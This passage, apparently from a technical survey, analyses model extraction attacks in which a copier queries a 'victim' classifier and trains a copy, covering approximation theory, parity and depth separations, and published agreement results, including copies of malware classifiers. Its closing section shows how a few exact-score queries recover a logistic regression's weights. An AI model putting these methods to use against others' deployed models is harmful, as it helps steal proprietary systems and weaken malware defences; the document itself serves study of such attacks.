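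The proof for a smooth g and a single input x starts with two units whose weights differ by a small amount h. Subtract one output from the other, divide by h, and the result approaches the derivative of g(wx + θ) with respect to w as h shrinks. At w = 0 this derivative is x·g′(θ), a multiple of x. Taking the kth derivative in the same way gives a multiple of xᵏ. If g is not a polynomial, then for every k some θ makes that multiple nonzero, so sums of units can approximate every power of x and hence every polynomial. By a theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, so sums of units can too. If g is a polynomial of degree k, however, every sum of units has degree at most k, no matter how many units it contains.

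Classifiers are not continuous, since the class jumps at the boundary. For inputs in the unit cube, *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) shows that a network with one hidden layer can still make the total volume of misclassified points as small as desired. The result does not guarantee where those points lie.

The version in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) is more useful for copying because it allows any probability distribution over the inputs. It covers every measurable function, including any classifier someone would use in practice. If the classes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the victim is a function that returns these numbers. For any ε > 0, some network comes within 0.4 of the victim's number except on inputs with total probability below ε. Rounding the network's output to the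 nearest class number gives a copy with d(s, t) < ε.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem lets the number of units grow without limit, but a model family as defined earlier has a fixed number of layers and units. A network with two hidden layers of 10 units is not a universal approximator, and its approximation gap for a complicated victim may be large. Hornik and colleagues explicitly left open how many units a given accuracy requires.

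*A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) shows that a network whose number of hidden units is the binomial coefficient (n + d choose d) can approximate any polynomial of degree d in n inputs to any accuracy. This holds for smooth activations such as the sigmoid. ReLU units produce only straight segments, so they need more units as the required accuracy rises. Cortes and Vapnik tested polynomial SVMs of up to degree 7 on images with 256 pixels, for which the formula gives about 16 trillion units. But a kernel (x·xᵢ)⁷ depends on the input x only through its dot product with the support vector xᵢ, which is a single number. Applying the formula with n = 1 gives eight units per support vector, or 2,400 for an SVM with 300 support vectors. The general bound can therefore be far larger than the network needed to copy a particular classifier.

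The number of units is also an incomplete measure of the resources a network needs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents a result that a network with a specially designed activation function can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, using a number of units that depends only on the number of inputs. The exact values of the weights must then contain all the detail of the function. Ordinary activations can lead to a milder form of the same problem. In the proof above, producing x⁷ means dividing by h⁷, so with h = 0.1 the output weights are roughly in the tens of millions and have to cancel almost perfectly. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such weights.

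Training may not reach good weights even when they exist, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) both point out. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from ordinary learning tasks, where they compared networks of equal width and depth, some starting from the weights of a fitted tree and others from random weights. On a wine classification task, after 50 passes through the data, the average score (macro-F1, which weights all classes equally) was 96.8% for the tree-based start and between 70.3% and 81.4% for three kinds of random start. The tree-based networks also used sigmoids in their first layer, so the starting weights may not explain the whole gap, and longer training might have closed it. On a banknote task, both kinds of start reached nearly 100%, and on a diabetes regression task the tree-based start did clearly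 worse.

Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in practice, the cause must be too few hidden units, inadequate learning or a target that is not a deterministic function of the input. If the victim classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, only the first two causes are possible, and the theorem covers only the number of hidden units.

The approximation theorem also does not determine how many queries a copier needs, because it assumes that the target function is given. That number depends on what the victim returns. For some victims, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when they saw only labels instead of scores, although the approximation gap was the same. A perfect fit to the victim's answers does not show that the copy has succeeded either. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with n hidden units can match any n recorded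 answers exactly, whatever rule produced them, and such a network may still disagree with the victim on most other inputs.

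## Why a simpler model can fail to copy a network

A network with enough hidden units can compute whatever naive Bayes, an SVM or a decision tree computes, but these simpler models can't always compute what a network does. For linear classifiers, four very short reviews are enough to prove this.

### Exclusive-or and parity

Suppose the reviews are "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", and a network labels them as a human reader would. Let x₁ be 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the adjective is "bad" and 0 if it is "good".

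| Review | x₁ | x₂ | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | positive |
| not good | 1 | 0 | negative |
| bad | 0 | 1 | negative |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | positive |

The label is negative when exactly one feature is 1, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR). A linear copy that answers "positive" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 would have to satisfy

b > 0, w₁ + b ≤ 0, w₂ + b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0.

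Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights satisfy all four. Setting w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = ½ satisfies three, and the copy gets only "not bad" wrong. If the four reviews are equally common, logistic regression, the linear SVM and naive Bayes all have an approximation gap of 25%.

A network with two hidden ReLU units can classify every review correctly by computing ½ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which has the right sign for each one. A linear classifier can do the same if given a third feature, x₁x₂, which is 1 only for the phrase "not bad". Many text classifiers have such features because they count pairs of adjacent words as well as single words.

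XOR is the smallest case of parity, which labels an input of n bits by whether the number of ones is odd or even. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, the best agreement that a linear classifier can reach is

½ + C(n−1, ⌊(n−1)/2⌋) / 2ⁿ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. That is 75% for n = 2, about 62% for n = 10 and about 54% for n = 100. The proof has four steps.

1. Group the inputs into pairs that differ only in bit i. The two members have opposite parity, so a classifier that gives both the same class is right about exactly one. If it separates them, it is right about both (R pairs) or wrong about both (W pairs). Its agreement is ½ + (R − W)/2ⁿ.
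2. Let i be the bit with the smallest weight. We can assume that no weight is negative, because replacing a bit with its opposite reverses the sign of its weight and only swaps the two parity classes.
3. The classifier separates a pair only if the other n − 1 bits give a score within a certain interval of length wᵢ. Switching on one more of those bits adds at least wᵢ, which takes the score out of the interval. So among the bit patterns that fall in the interval, none contains another.
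4. By a theorem of Sperner, a collection of subsets of n − 1 items in which none contains another has at most C(n−1, ⌊(n−1)/2⌋) members. A classifier that counts the ones and changes its answer in the middle of the range reaches this limit.

A ReLU network computes n-bit parity exactly with n hidden units. Each unit receives the number of ones in the input, and their combined output zigzags between 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

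### VC dimension

Learning theorists compare families of classifiers by their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family shatters. A family shatters a set if, for every way of dividing the points into two classes, some member of the family produces that division. Linear classifiers with two features shatter any three points that don't lie on one line, but no set of four. For example, they cannot produce the XOR labelling of a square's corners, which puts each diagonal pair in its own class. With d features, their VC dimension is d + 1.

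For networks the dimension grows with both the number of weights and the depth. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and offsets and L layers lies between

c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W

for some constants c and C. The lower bound comes from a network that stores many labels in the binary digits of a single weight and uses its later layers to read out the right digit. One version of this network has 200 inputs, 503 layers and 3,302 weights and offsets, and it shatters a set of 10,000 points. A linear classifier with 200 inputs can shatter at most 201.

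The network can produce all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings of those 10,000 points, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. Linear classifiers can produce at most about 10⁴²⁸, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which limits the number of labellings that a family of given VC dimension can produce. This is so few that nearly all of the network's labellings differ from every linear classifier's on more than a quarter of the points.

If the victim's model family has a larger VC dimension than the copy's, some victims in that family cannot be copied exactly, but a particular victim still might be. For example, logistic regression can perfectly copy a network whose weights happen to reproduce naive Bayes, even though the network's family has a large VC dimension. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, suggested that simpler copies of complex models did worse because of their lower capacity, and left the theory to future work. That explanation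 may well be right, but comparing VC dimensions cannot confirm it.

### More than one kind of simplicity

Decision trees and linear classifiers are both considered simple, but each fails on some functions that the other computes easily. For example, a majority vote over 101 words is positive if at least 51 of them occur. A linear classifier can compute this by giving every word the same weight. A decision tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, but it checks at most ten words on any input. If each word occurs independently with probability one half, the best such tree predicts the majority vote of the ten words it checks, and it agrees with the full vote on only about 60% of inputs.

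A decision tree of depth two can compute the XOR of two bits exactly. But on the parity of 11 bits, a tree of depth ten leaves at least one bit of every input unread. Flipping an unread bit changes the parity but not the tree's output, so the tree matches the parity on exactly half of the inputs.

| Victim (bits uniformly random) | Best linear copy | Best tree of depth ten | ReLU network with 11 hidden units |
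|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of 2 bits | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of 11 bits | 62% | 50% | 100% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 100% | 60% | 100% |

VC dimension doesn't rank the families sensibly either. An SVM with a radial basis function kernel can fit any labelling of any finite set of distinct points, and so can a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. If the number of stored examples is unlimited, both have infinite VC dimension, while any network of fixed size has a smaller one. They can approximate almost any victim, but the number of examples they need limits them in practice.

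Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, trace this need to the fact that such a model's answer at a point depends mostly on the training examples nearby. For a wide class of kernel estimators, if reaching a given error takes n₁ examples with one feature, it takes on the order of n₁^((4+d)/5) with d features. If 100 examples are enough for one feature, ten features require roughly 400,000. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a classifier that takes a vote among all stored examples within a distance h. The number of examples required grows like 1/hᵈ, so with ten features, halving h multiplies the number by 1,024. Fewer examples are needed when the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, since Bengio and colleagues note that the requirement then depends on the dimension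 of that surface rather than the number of features.

The number of examples also depends on how often the victim changes its answer. If a straight line through the input space crosses the victim's boundary 2k times, an SVM with this kernel needs at least k support vectors to reproduce those crossings. Bengio and colleagues proved that for the parity of d bits, such an SVM needs at least 2^(d−1) support vectors, or 524,288 for 20 bits. Their proof assumes that the support vectors are strings of bits, as they would be if the copier queried ordinary inputs with binary features. If the support vectors could be placed anywhere, d + 1 would be enough. Nearest neighbours do badly on parity because changing any single bit of an input reverses its label.

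### Kernel methods against trained networks

Parity on all d bits is an extreme victim. A result about parities of only a few bits is more relevant to copying because it holds for every kernel, even when the copier chooses the queries. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) considers uniformly random inputs of d bits and a victim that returns the parity of some k of those bits as +1 or −1. A kernel method trained on n examples returns a score of the form Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), which is a weighted sum of n functions. The copier fixes these functions by choosing the queries, and the victim's answers affect only the weights αᵢ.

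There are C(d, k) possible victims, and as functions they are mutually orthogonal and have length one. A space of n dimensions can capture, on average, at most a share n/C(d, k) of their squared length. To guarantee an expected squared error of at most ε for every one of these victims, a kernel method therefore needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)·C(d, k)

examples. The bound holds for any set of queries, provided that the copier picks them all before seeing an answer.

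With k = 2 this is the XOR problem again, but with the two relevant words hidden among d. For d = 1,000 there are 499,500 possible pairs, and reaching an error of 0.1 takes at least 449,550 queries. A trained network needs far fewer as d grows. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on random examples by standard gradient steps on both layers at once. For large enough d and suitable settings, the average loss after d·polylog(d) examples (d times some power of log d) tends to zero as d grows. The probability that training fails shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. The disagreement also tends to zero, because the loss on every wrong answer is at least 2 ln 2.

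The network gains its advantage by changing its own features. Early in training, the hidden units develop almost independently, and in many of them the weights on the two relevant bits grow exponentially fast. Those units then dominate the output. A kernel, by contrast, has a fixed measure of similarity, in which the 998 irrelevant words count as much as the two that matter. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already proved a similar result in *Regularization Matters*, where a network's best regularised solution needs O(d) examples and the kernel that describes the same network when its weights barely move needs Ω(d²). Glasgow then showed that ordinary training reaches such a solution. Her theorem leaves the power of log d unspecified, however, so we can't use it to work out how large d must be before the network needs fewer examples than the kernel.

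A kernel method can fail to copy even a single neuron accurately. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers a victim whose score is σ(w·x), for a fixed nonlinear function σ. Gradient descent on a model of the same form learns this score from about d log d examples. For any whole number ℓ, kernels that depend only on lengths and angles, such as the radial basis function kernel, still have an error above zero when the number of examples is between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ). This error comes from the part of σ that polynomials of degree ℓ cannot capture. But if σ is ReLU and the victim returns only whether its score exceeds some positive threshold, the victim is a linear classifier, so logistic regression has no approximation gap.

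For larger k the separation becomes exponential. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, used victims that compute the parity of k hidden bits out of n, with k odd. Half of the inputs are uniformly random, and in the other half the k bits are all equal. Their lower bound covers any linear classifier on N fixed features with values between −1 and 1 and a weight vector no longer than B. If k ≤ n/16, then for some choice of the k bits its hinge loss, the average of max(0, 1 − label × score), is at least

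½ − B√N / (2ᵏ√2).

To get well below ½, either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with k. A network with 2q hidden units, trained by T steps of gradient descent, reaches with high probability a disagreement of at most

O(k¹⁰/q + k⁸/√q + qk/√n + k²√q/T).

This bound approaches zero if q, n and T grow fast enough. But it is small only when q is well above k¹⁶ and n is well above q²k², so n must exceed roughly k³⁴. The theorem is therefore about rates of growth rather than networks of practical size.

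The lower bound on hinge loss also allows a copy to agree with the victim on most inputs. A copy that uses only one of the k bits is always right on the half of the inputs where those bits are equal and right half of the time on the rest, so it agrees with the victim on 75% of inputs, even though its hinge loss is exactly ½. Hsu's bound on squared error doesn't rule out high agreement either, because a copy whose scores are tiny but have the right sign has a large squared error and perfect agreement.

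These separations all assume a particular distribution of inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removed that assumption. The victims divide their input into m blocks of m² bits and output "yes" if, in at least one block, certain bits have prescribed values. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learns every such victim under every input distribution, to an expected disagreement of at most ε, using exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))) operations. Any fixed set of features on which linear classifiers can represent all these victims must contain at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0. The training procedure is somewhat artificial, because the network's units are divided into the right blocks in advance and the hidden layer takes a single, deliberately noisy step. The lower bound also concerns exact representation, so it doesn't establish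 how often a smaller set of features would give the wrong class.

### Depth

Even another network can be too simple to copy a deep one. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proved this for a victim with a single input between 0 and 1. For any positive whole numbers k, l and m with

m ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1),

there are 2ᵏ labelled points that a ReLU network with 2k layers of two units classifies perfectly, while every ReLU network with l layers of at most m units gets at least one sixth of them wrong. With k = 23, for instance, a victim of 46 layers and 92 units labels about 8.4 million points. Any copy with two layers of up to 512 units each disagrees with it on at least a sixth of them.

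The labels alternate from each point to the next. The deep network uses two layers to compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further application of this function doubles the number of peaks, so k applications give 2^(k−1) peaks. A shallow network gains straight segments much more slowly, because adding units to a layer adds segments while adding a layer multiplies them. With l layers of m units, it has at most (2m)ˡ segments, and each can cross the threshold between the classes at most once. Points between two neighboring crossings all get the same label, so wherever there are three or more of them, at least a third are labeled wrongly.

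The same count applies to decision trees, since a tree with one input and t leaves is a function with t flat segments. A tree with a million leaves misclassifies at least a sixth of these 8.4 million points. The result on crossings implies that an SVM with a radial basis function kernel would need about 4.2 million support vectors to match every label.

A difference of just one hidden layer can also matter. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a result by Eldan and Shamir, who found functions of many inputs that a network with two hidden layers can compute at moderate width. A network with one hidden layer cannot approximate these functions unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

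### Victims that training produces

These theorems show that some victims are hard to copy, but a copier can only target victims that someone managed to train. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that Telgarsky's theorem is not about training. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) calls such results in a sense "too strong", because if a function is so irregular that no shallow network can approximate it, gradient training may fail to learn it even with a deep network. The paper then proves a separation for a case in which training the deeper network succeeds.

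Parity over many bits raises the same doubt. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), the training gradient is almost the same whichever parity function is the target, so it gives the network hardly any information about which bits matter. This does not prove that training must fail, but Barzilai reports that researchers strongly believe standard networks cannot learn general parities efficiently. By contrast, Glasgow's theorem shows that ordinary training can learn the XOR of two words, and a linear copy of the resulting network would still agree with it on at most about 75% of uniformly random inputs.

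Real inputs are not uniformly random, and their distribution can greatly change the gap. In the review example, a linear classifier can get any three of the four reviews right, so the best one misclassifies only the rarest, and the approximation gap is that review's frequency. If "not bad" makes up 2% of the reviews and each of the others is more common, the gap is 2%, even though the victim computes the same function as before.

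Parity behaves similarly when ones are rare. Suppose the victim outputs whether a document contains an odd number of ten particular words, and each word independently appears in 5% of documents. Most documents contain none of the words or just one. A linear copy that outputs "odd" whenever any of them occurs is therefore wrong only when a nonzero even number of them occur. It agrees with the victim on 92% of documents, whereas the limit for a linear copy on uniformly random bits is 62%.

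A simpler model will fail to copy a trained network, no matter how many queries the copier makes, only if every model in the simpler family disagrees with the network on a substantial share of the inputs that matter. A large or deep network does not necessarily meet this condition, and there is evidence that many trained networks are close to simple functions.

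## Agreement measured in both directions

*Transferability in Machine Learning* contains a grid of the kind described earlier, with five families of victim and two families of copy. The researchers used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained each victim on 50,000 images and then copied it twice, once with a neural network and once with a logistic regression. The copier saw only labels. The network copy had the same layers as the network victim.

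### Five digit classifiers and two kinds of copy

The copier started with 100 images and collected more in rounds. In each round, it trained the copy, made an altered version of every image collected so far and sent the altered versions to the victim. To alter an image, the copier shifted each pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the copy's score for the class the victim had given. This mostly moves images away from the copy's class boundary. For the results below, the copier reversed the direction every three rounds, which also produces images closer to the boundary. The collection doubles each round, so ten rounds take 102,400 queries by the paper's count.

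| Copy (row) / victim (column) | Network | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| Logistic regression | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |
| Network's lead, in points | 20.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 27.0 | 14.7 |

A network trained to copy the logistic regression agreed with it on 89.16% of images, but a logistic regression trained to copy the network agreed with it on only 69.20%. A second network copied the first with 89.28% agreement, so the network was not harder to copy, and the low agreement was due to the logistic regression's weakness as a copy.

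The logistic victim's column shows whether logistic copies are weak whatever they copy. There the logistic copy trailed the network copy by 5 points. Its approximation gap was zero, so all of its 16% disagreement was learning error. Subtracting these 5 points from the 20 by which it trailed when the victim was the network leaves about 15 points that depend on the mismatch between copy and victim.

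In the same column, the network copied the logistic regression better than another logistic regression did, so a matched copy is a control and does not set an upper limit on agreement.

The 15 points also depend on how the copier chose the queries. When the copier never reversed the direction, the logistic copy trailed by 13 points on the network and 10 on the logistic regression, a difference of 3. With a variant that makes fewer queries (3,600), the difference is about 11. The two copies also trained on different images, because each copy's scores determined how the copier altered the pixels. The grid therefore compares combinations of a model family and a set of queries.

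Task accuracies limit how much of the failure the model family can explain. Karmakar and Basu trained a logistic regression on MNIST's true labels, and it classified 90.82% of test images correctly. If the network victim was at least 95% accurate, a modest figure for MNIST, it could disagree with that logistic regression on at most about 14% of images. The two would then agree on at least about 86%. The copy agreed with the network on only 69.20%, about 17 points less, so more than half of its disagreement would be learning error.

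The researchers also tried linear SVMs as copies, but the results don't strongly support the 2017 claim that an SVM cannot copy a network. The SVM copy agreed with the network on 11.98% of images, barely better than always giving the same digit. But it agreed with the logistic regression on only 11.97%, even though the approximation gap there is zero because the SVM and the logistic regression both pick the class with the highest of ten weighted sums.

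With the SVM as victim, an SVM copy reached 79.80% agreement and a logistic copy 82.19%. Logistic regression could copy the SVM, but not the reverse, and the gap was 70 points. Since the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same classifiers, the failure must come from the queries or the training. The SVM copies used a different rule for altering images, and the researchers suggested that future work try other rules.

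### Letters as queries for digit classifiers

Karmakar and Basu compared logistic regression with a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Their victims also classified MNIST digits and returned only labels, but their copier queried them with images of handwritten letters, sending 5,130 to the logistic victim and 5,440 to the CNN. The column headings in their results table conflict with their text and appear to be swapped. The figures here follow the text, which matches another table in the paper.

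They measured the copies' task accuracy, not their agreement with the victim, but the error rates of victim and copy limit how high or low that agreement can be. The ranges below assume the victims were as accurate as those in the paper's main experiments.

| Victim (accuracy) | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (90.82%) | Logistic regression | 82.37% | 73–92% |
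| Logistic regression (90.82%) | CNN | 85.41% | 76–95% |
| CNN (94.83%) | Logistic regression | 57.81% | 53–63% |
| CNN (94.83%) | CNN | 91.63% | 86–97% |

The two copies did about equally well on the logistic victim. The CNN copy's 3-point lead means little because the logistic copy's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. On the CNN victim, the ranges don't overlap, and the logistic copy agreed with the victim at least 23 points less often than the CNN copy did. As in the other MNIST grid, the CNN is easy to copy with another CNN, and the logistic copy does badly only when the victim is a CNN.

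The logistic model's lower capacity, which Karmakar and Basu blamed, can explain only part of the disagreement. The logistic regression with 90.82% accuracy must agree with the CNN on at least 85% of digits, but the logistic copy agreed on at most 63%. At least 22 percentage points of the copy's disagreement were therefore learning error, as with the logistic copy in the other grid.

The likely reason is that the copier's queries did not resemble the test images. If the copy's family contains the victim, the copy that is best on letters can also be the best on digits. Otherwise, the copy has to make mistakes somewhere, and training puts them where they reduce agreement on the queries least. In the earlier example of four short reviews, the best linear copy misclassifies whichever review is rarest among the queries. Suppose "good" makes up 5% of the queries but 40% of real reviews. A linear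 copy trained on those queries may misclassify "good", which lowers its agreement by 5 percentage points on the queries and 40 on real reviews. Another linear copy that misclassifies only "not bad" might lose almost no agreement on real reviews. A network copy can get all four right, so the mix of queries matters less.

A third comparison in the same paper fits this explanation. The victim was a ResNet that classified CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes with 91.82% accuracy. The copier used 8,429 photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with different classes. A plainer CNN copy reached 56.11% accuracy with Karmakar and Basu's own method of choosing queries and between 37% and 42% with five other methods. An 18-layer ResNet copy reached between 70% and 72% with all six, so its accuracy depended much less on the choice of queries.

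But a copy of the same model type as its victim can also be sensitive to the queries used. When the copier had only 1,863 letters, logistic copies of a logistic victim ranged from 47% to 74% accuracy, depending on the query method.

### The limit for identical networks

Jagielski and colleagues measured the 93.4% agreement mentioned earlier, between a victim and a copy trained with the same data and settings. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, on which their networks were about 90% accurate. The victim and the copy started from different random weights and saw the training images in different random orders. When the copy was given exactly the same starting weights and image order as the victim, agreement rose only to 93.7%. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processor, whose calculations can vary slightly from run to run.

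The networks disagreed much more often on unusual inputs. With different starting weights and image order, they agreed on 67.1% of test images altered to mislead the victim and 60.2% of images made of random pixels.

The limit also varies with the task, so other victims need their own controls. On photographs of house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues' victim was 97.36% accurate, and a copy agreed with it on 97.61% of test images after 4,000 queries. (The copier also trained on images that the victim had not labelled.)

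Some of this agreement comes from both models learning the same task well, as another of their experiments illustrates. They copied a victim image network with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images, into ResNets of 50 and 200 layers, using 1.3 million ImageNet photographs as queries. By a loose measure that considers the five highest-scoring classes, the smaller copy agreed with the victim on 94.64% of test images and the larger on 96.24%.

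Networks of the same two sizes, trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels without querying the victim, reached 93.93% and 95.11%. The victim's answers therefore added only about one point, less than the 1.6 points gained by using the larger network.

### Copying one network with another

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* that copying a deep image classifier works less well when the copy is a network with a different architecture from the victim's.

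Their matched results depended heavily on the victim, even though every victim and copy was a 34-layer ResNet and the queries were 100,000 ImageNet photographs. On traffic signs, the copy was 94.8% accurate and the victim 98.1%, so they must have agreed on at least 92.9% of test images. On photographs of retinas, which the victim graded for diabetic eye disease, the copy was 53.5% accurate and the victim 71.1%, so they agreed on at most 82.4%. A mismatched copy with 80% agreement would therefore be much worse than the matched copy on traffic signs, but could be close to it on retinas.

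A copy with a different architecture can agree with the victim more often than a copy with the same one. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, copied a CNN that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and labels it harmless or malicious. A copy with the same architecture agreed with the victim on 80.11% of programs. They also turned the programs into pictures and trained copies based on Inception V3, an image network already trained on photographs. These copies reached 82.19% or 88.65% agreement, depending on how the pictures were drawn.

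But these percentages are weak evidence about architecture, because malicious programs made up 82.7% of the test set. If the victim was 93% accurate on that set, as it was in Ali and Eshete's own evaluation, it classified between 76% and 90% of the programs as malicious. A copy that classified every program as malicious would have agreed with the victim on that same share, so it may have done as well as any of the three trained copies. The copies based on Inception V3 also differed from the victim in their input and training. They received pictures instead of bytes, and only their last layer was trained on the victim's outputs, so each was in effect a linear classifier on ready-made features.

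Karmakar and Basu copied a news classifier based on BERT, a language model that Google trained on large amounts of text. The original was 98.65% accurate, and a second BERT model, trained on its answers to 474 articles from another news collection, was 85.45% accurate. Given these accuracies, the two must have agreed on between 84% and 87% of test articles. Both models were BERT, so this result only covers copying between models of the same kind. Training naive Bayes and an SVM on the same 474 answers would have repeated, with a newer network, the 2017 test of simpler classifiers copying a deep one. The BERT copy would have served as the control that the 2017 accounts lack.

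### Trees and tabular data

The decision tree has the lowest figures in the MNIST grid. The network copied it with 61.10% agreement, and the logistic regression copied it with 34.14%. The researchers suggested that trees are hard to copy because they are not differentiable, meaning their output jumps instead of changing smoothly. But nearest-neighbour classifiers are not differentiable either, and the network copied one with 85.67% agreement. Also, the method for altering images uses only the copy's gradients, so the victim doesn't need to have any.

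A network can represent a tree closely, as the earlier construction shows, so the approximation gap is probably not the main problem. Comparing accuracies also suggests this. If the tree classified 80% of digits correctly and a network trained on the true labels classified 95% correctly, the two would agree on at least 75% of images, and that network would have been a better copy than the one trained by querying the tree. The altered images may have made the copy worse. A tree compares single pixels with thresholds, so shifting many pixels at once can push an image across several thresholds, into parts of the tree that real digits rarely reach.

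The MNIST grid has no tree copies, so it cannot show whether another tree would have done better. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal made that comparison in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), using tabular datasets that included records of income, credit and criminal reoffending. They copied decision trees with trees and with networks, and copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, with forests and with networks. The network copies always did worse. On the reoffending data, forest copies agreed with forest victims on at least 98% of test records after 3,000 queries, so the victims were not hard to copy with a model of their own family. Here the simpler family made the better copy, the reverse of the 2017 result.

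Khouna and colleagues attributed the difference to the shape of the boundaries. A tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes, and another tree has boundaries of the same kind from the start, while a network has to learn them.

Their network was also small, with two hidden layers of 20 units. The victims included trees of depth ten, which can have up to 1,024 leaves, and the exact construction needs a unit for each leaf. Some of the network's disagreement may therefore have been an approximation gap that a larger network would have avoided. Along with each label, the victim's owner gave the copier a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar input that the victim puts in a different class. Each pair of inputs shows roughly where a boundary lies, and a tree copy may use these pairs better than a network does.

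Ali and Eshete tested several copies of a second malware classifier, a LightGBM model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The copies trained on the victim's labels for up to 150,000 programs. On 50,000 other programs, half of them malicious, a single decision tree agreed with the victim on 86.3%, a random forest on 87.7%, nearest neighbours on 89.9% and another LightGBM model on 97.1%.

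The matched copy appears to lead by 7 points, but its reported accuracy and agreement are hard to reconcile. On held-out programs, the copy was 88% accurate and the victim was 97.3% accurate. Two models with those accuracies on the same programs can agree on at most about 91% of them, and the copy's reported agreement is higher than that. The copy's accuracy and agreement must therefore come from programs or labels that differ in some important way, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The results for the other three copies don't have this conflict.

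Trees can be hard to copy, even with other trees. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models from five families could be copied by models of the same family on six tabular datasets. The copier received class probabilities and made at most 1,000 queries. The averages below are calculated from their results for each dataset.

| Family of victim and copy | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Average |
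|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.0% | 97.9% | 87% |
| Naive Bayes | 75.4% | 89.9% | 83% |
| Random forest | 73.4% | 91.3% | 83% |
| Decision tree | 49.6% | 89.9% | 75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.1% | 86.7% | 72% |

The lowest agreement, 49.6%, was between a tree that classified pen-written digits from 16 measurements of each digit and another tree trained to copy it. A network that reached 50% agreement with the same queries would have copied the victim about as well, even though 50% looks like a failure. A tree could have matched the victim exactly or almost exactly, so the low agreement came from learning error. On a crop dataset, the same procedure copied a tree with 89.9% agreement, so not every tree is hard to copy.

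Magara and colleagues also compared methods of choosing queries while keeping the victim and the copy's family fixed. A basic method started from a few real records and changed randomly chosen features in fixed steps. With 1,000 queries, it produced a logistic copy of the logistic crop classifier that agreed with the victim on 38.9% of test records. Their improved method used unlabelled records to find typical values for each feature, and searched for boundaries between records that the victim put in different classes. With the same number of queries, its copy reached 91.6% agreement. The difference of 53 percentage points is almost twice the largest lead of the network copies over the logistic copies on MNIST.

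## What the copy costs in queries, and what the copier must know

Much of the disagreement in the previous section was learning error, which more or better queries can reduce. The number of queries the copier needs depends largely on how much each answer reveals and whether the copier knows the victim's model family.

### Matched copies

A copier who sees exact scores can calculate the weights of a two-class logistic regression. The score is p = σ(w·x + b), and reversing σ gives

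ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

Each answer is therefore a linear equation in the weights and the offset. With two features there are three unknowns, so three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The solution is b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. With d features, d + 1 queries are enough, as long as the queried points don't all lie on one hyperplane. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this number doesn't depend on how much data the owner used to train the victim, so even a model trained on a very large dataset can be copied with few queries.

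The same trick works for multiclass logistic regression with a softmax output, because the logarithm of the ratio of any two class probabilities is linear in the features. In principle, d + 1 exact answers are again enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead used a general-purpose optimizer with one query per parameter, and their copy agreed fully with the original.

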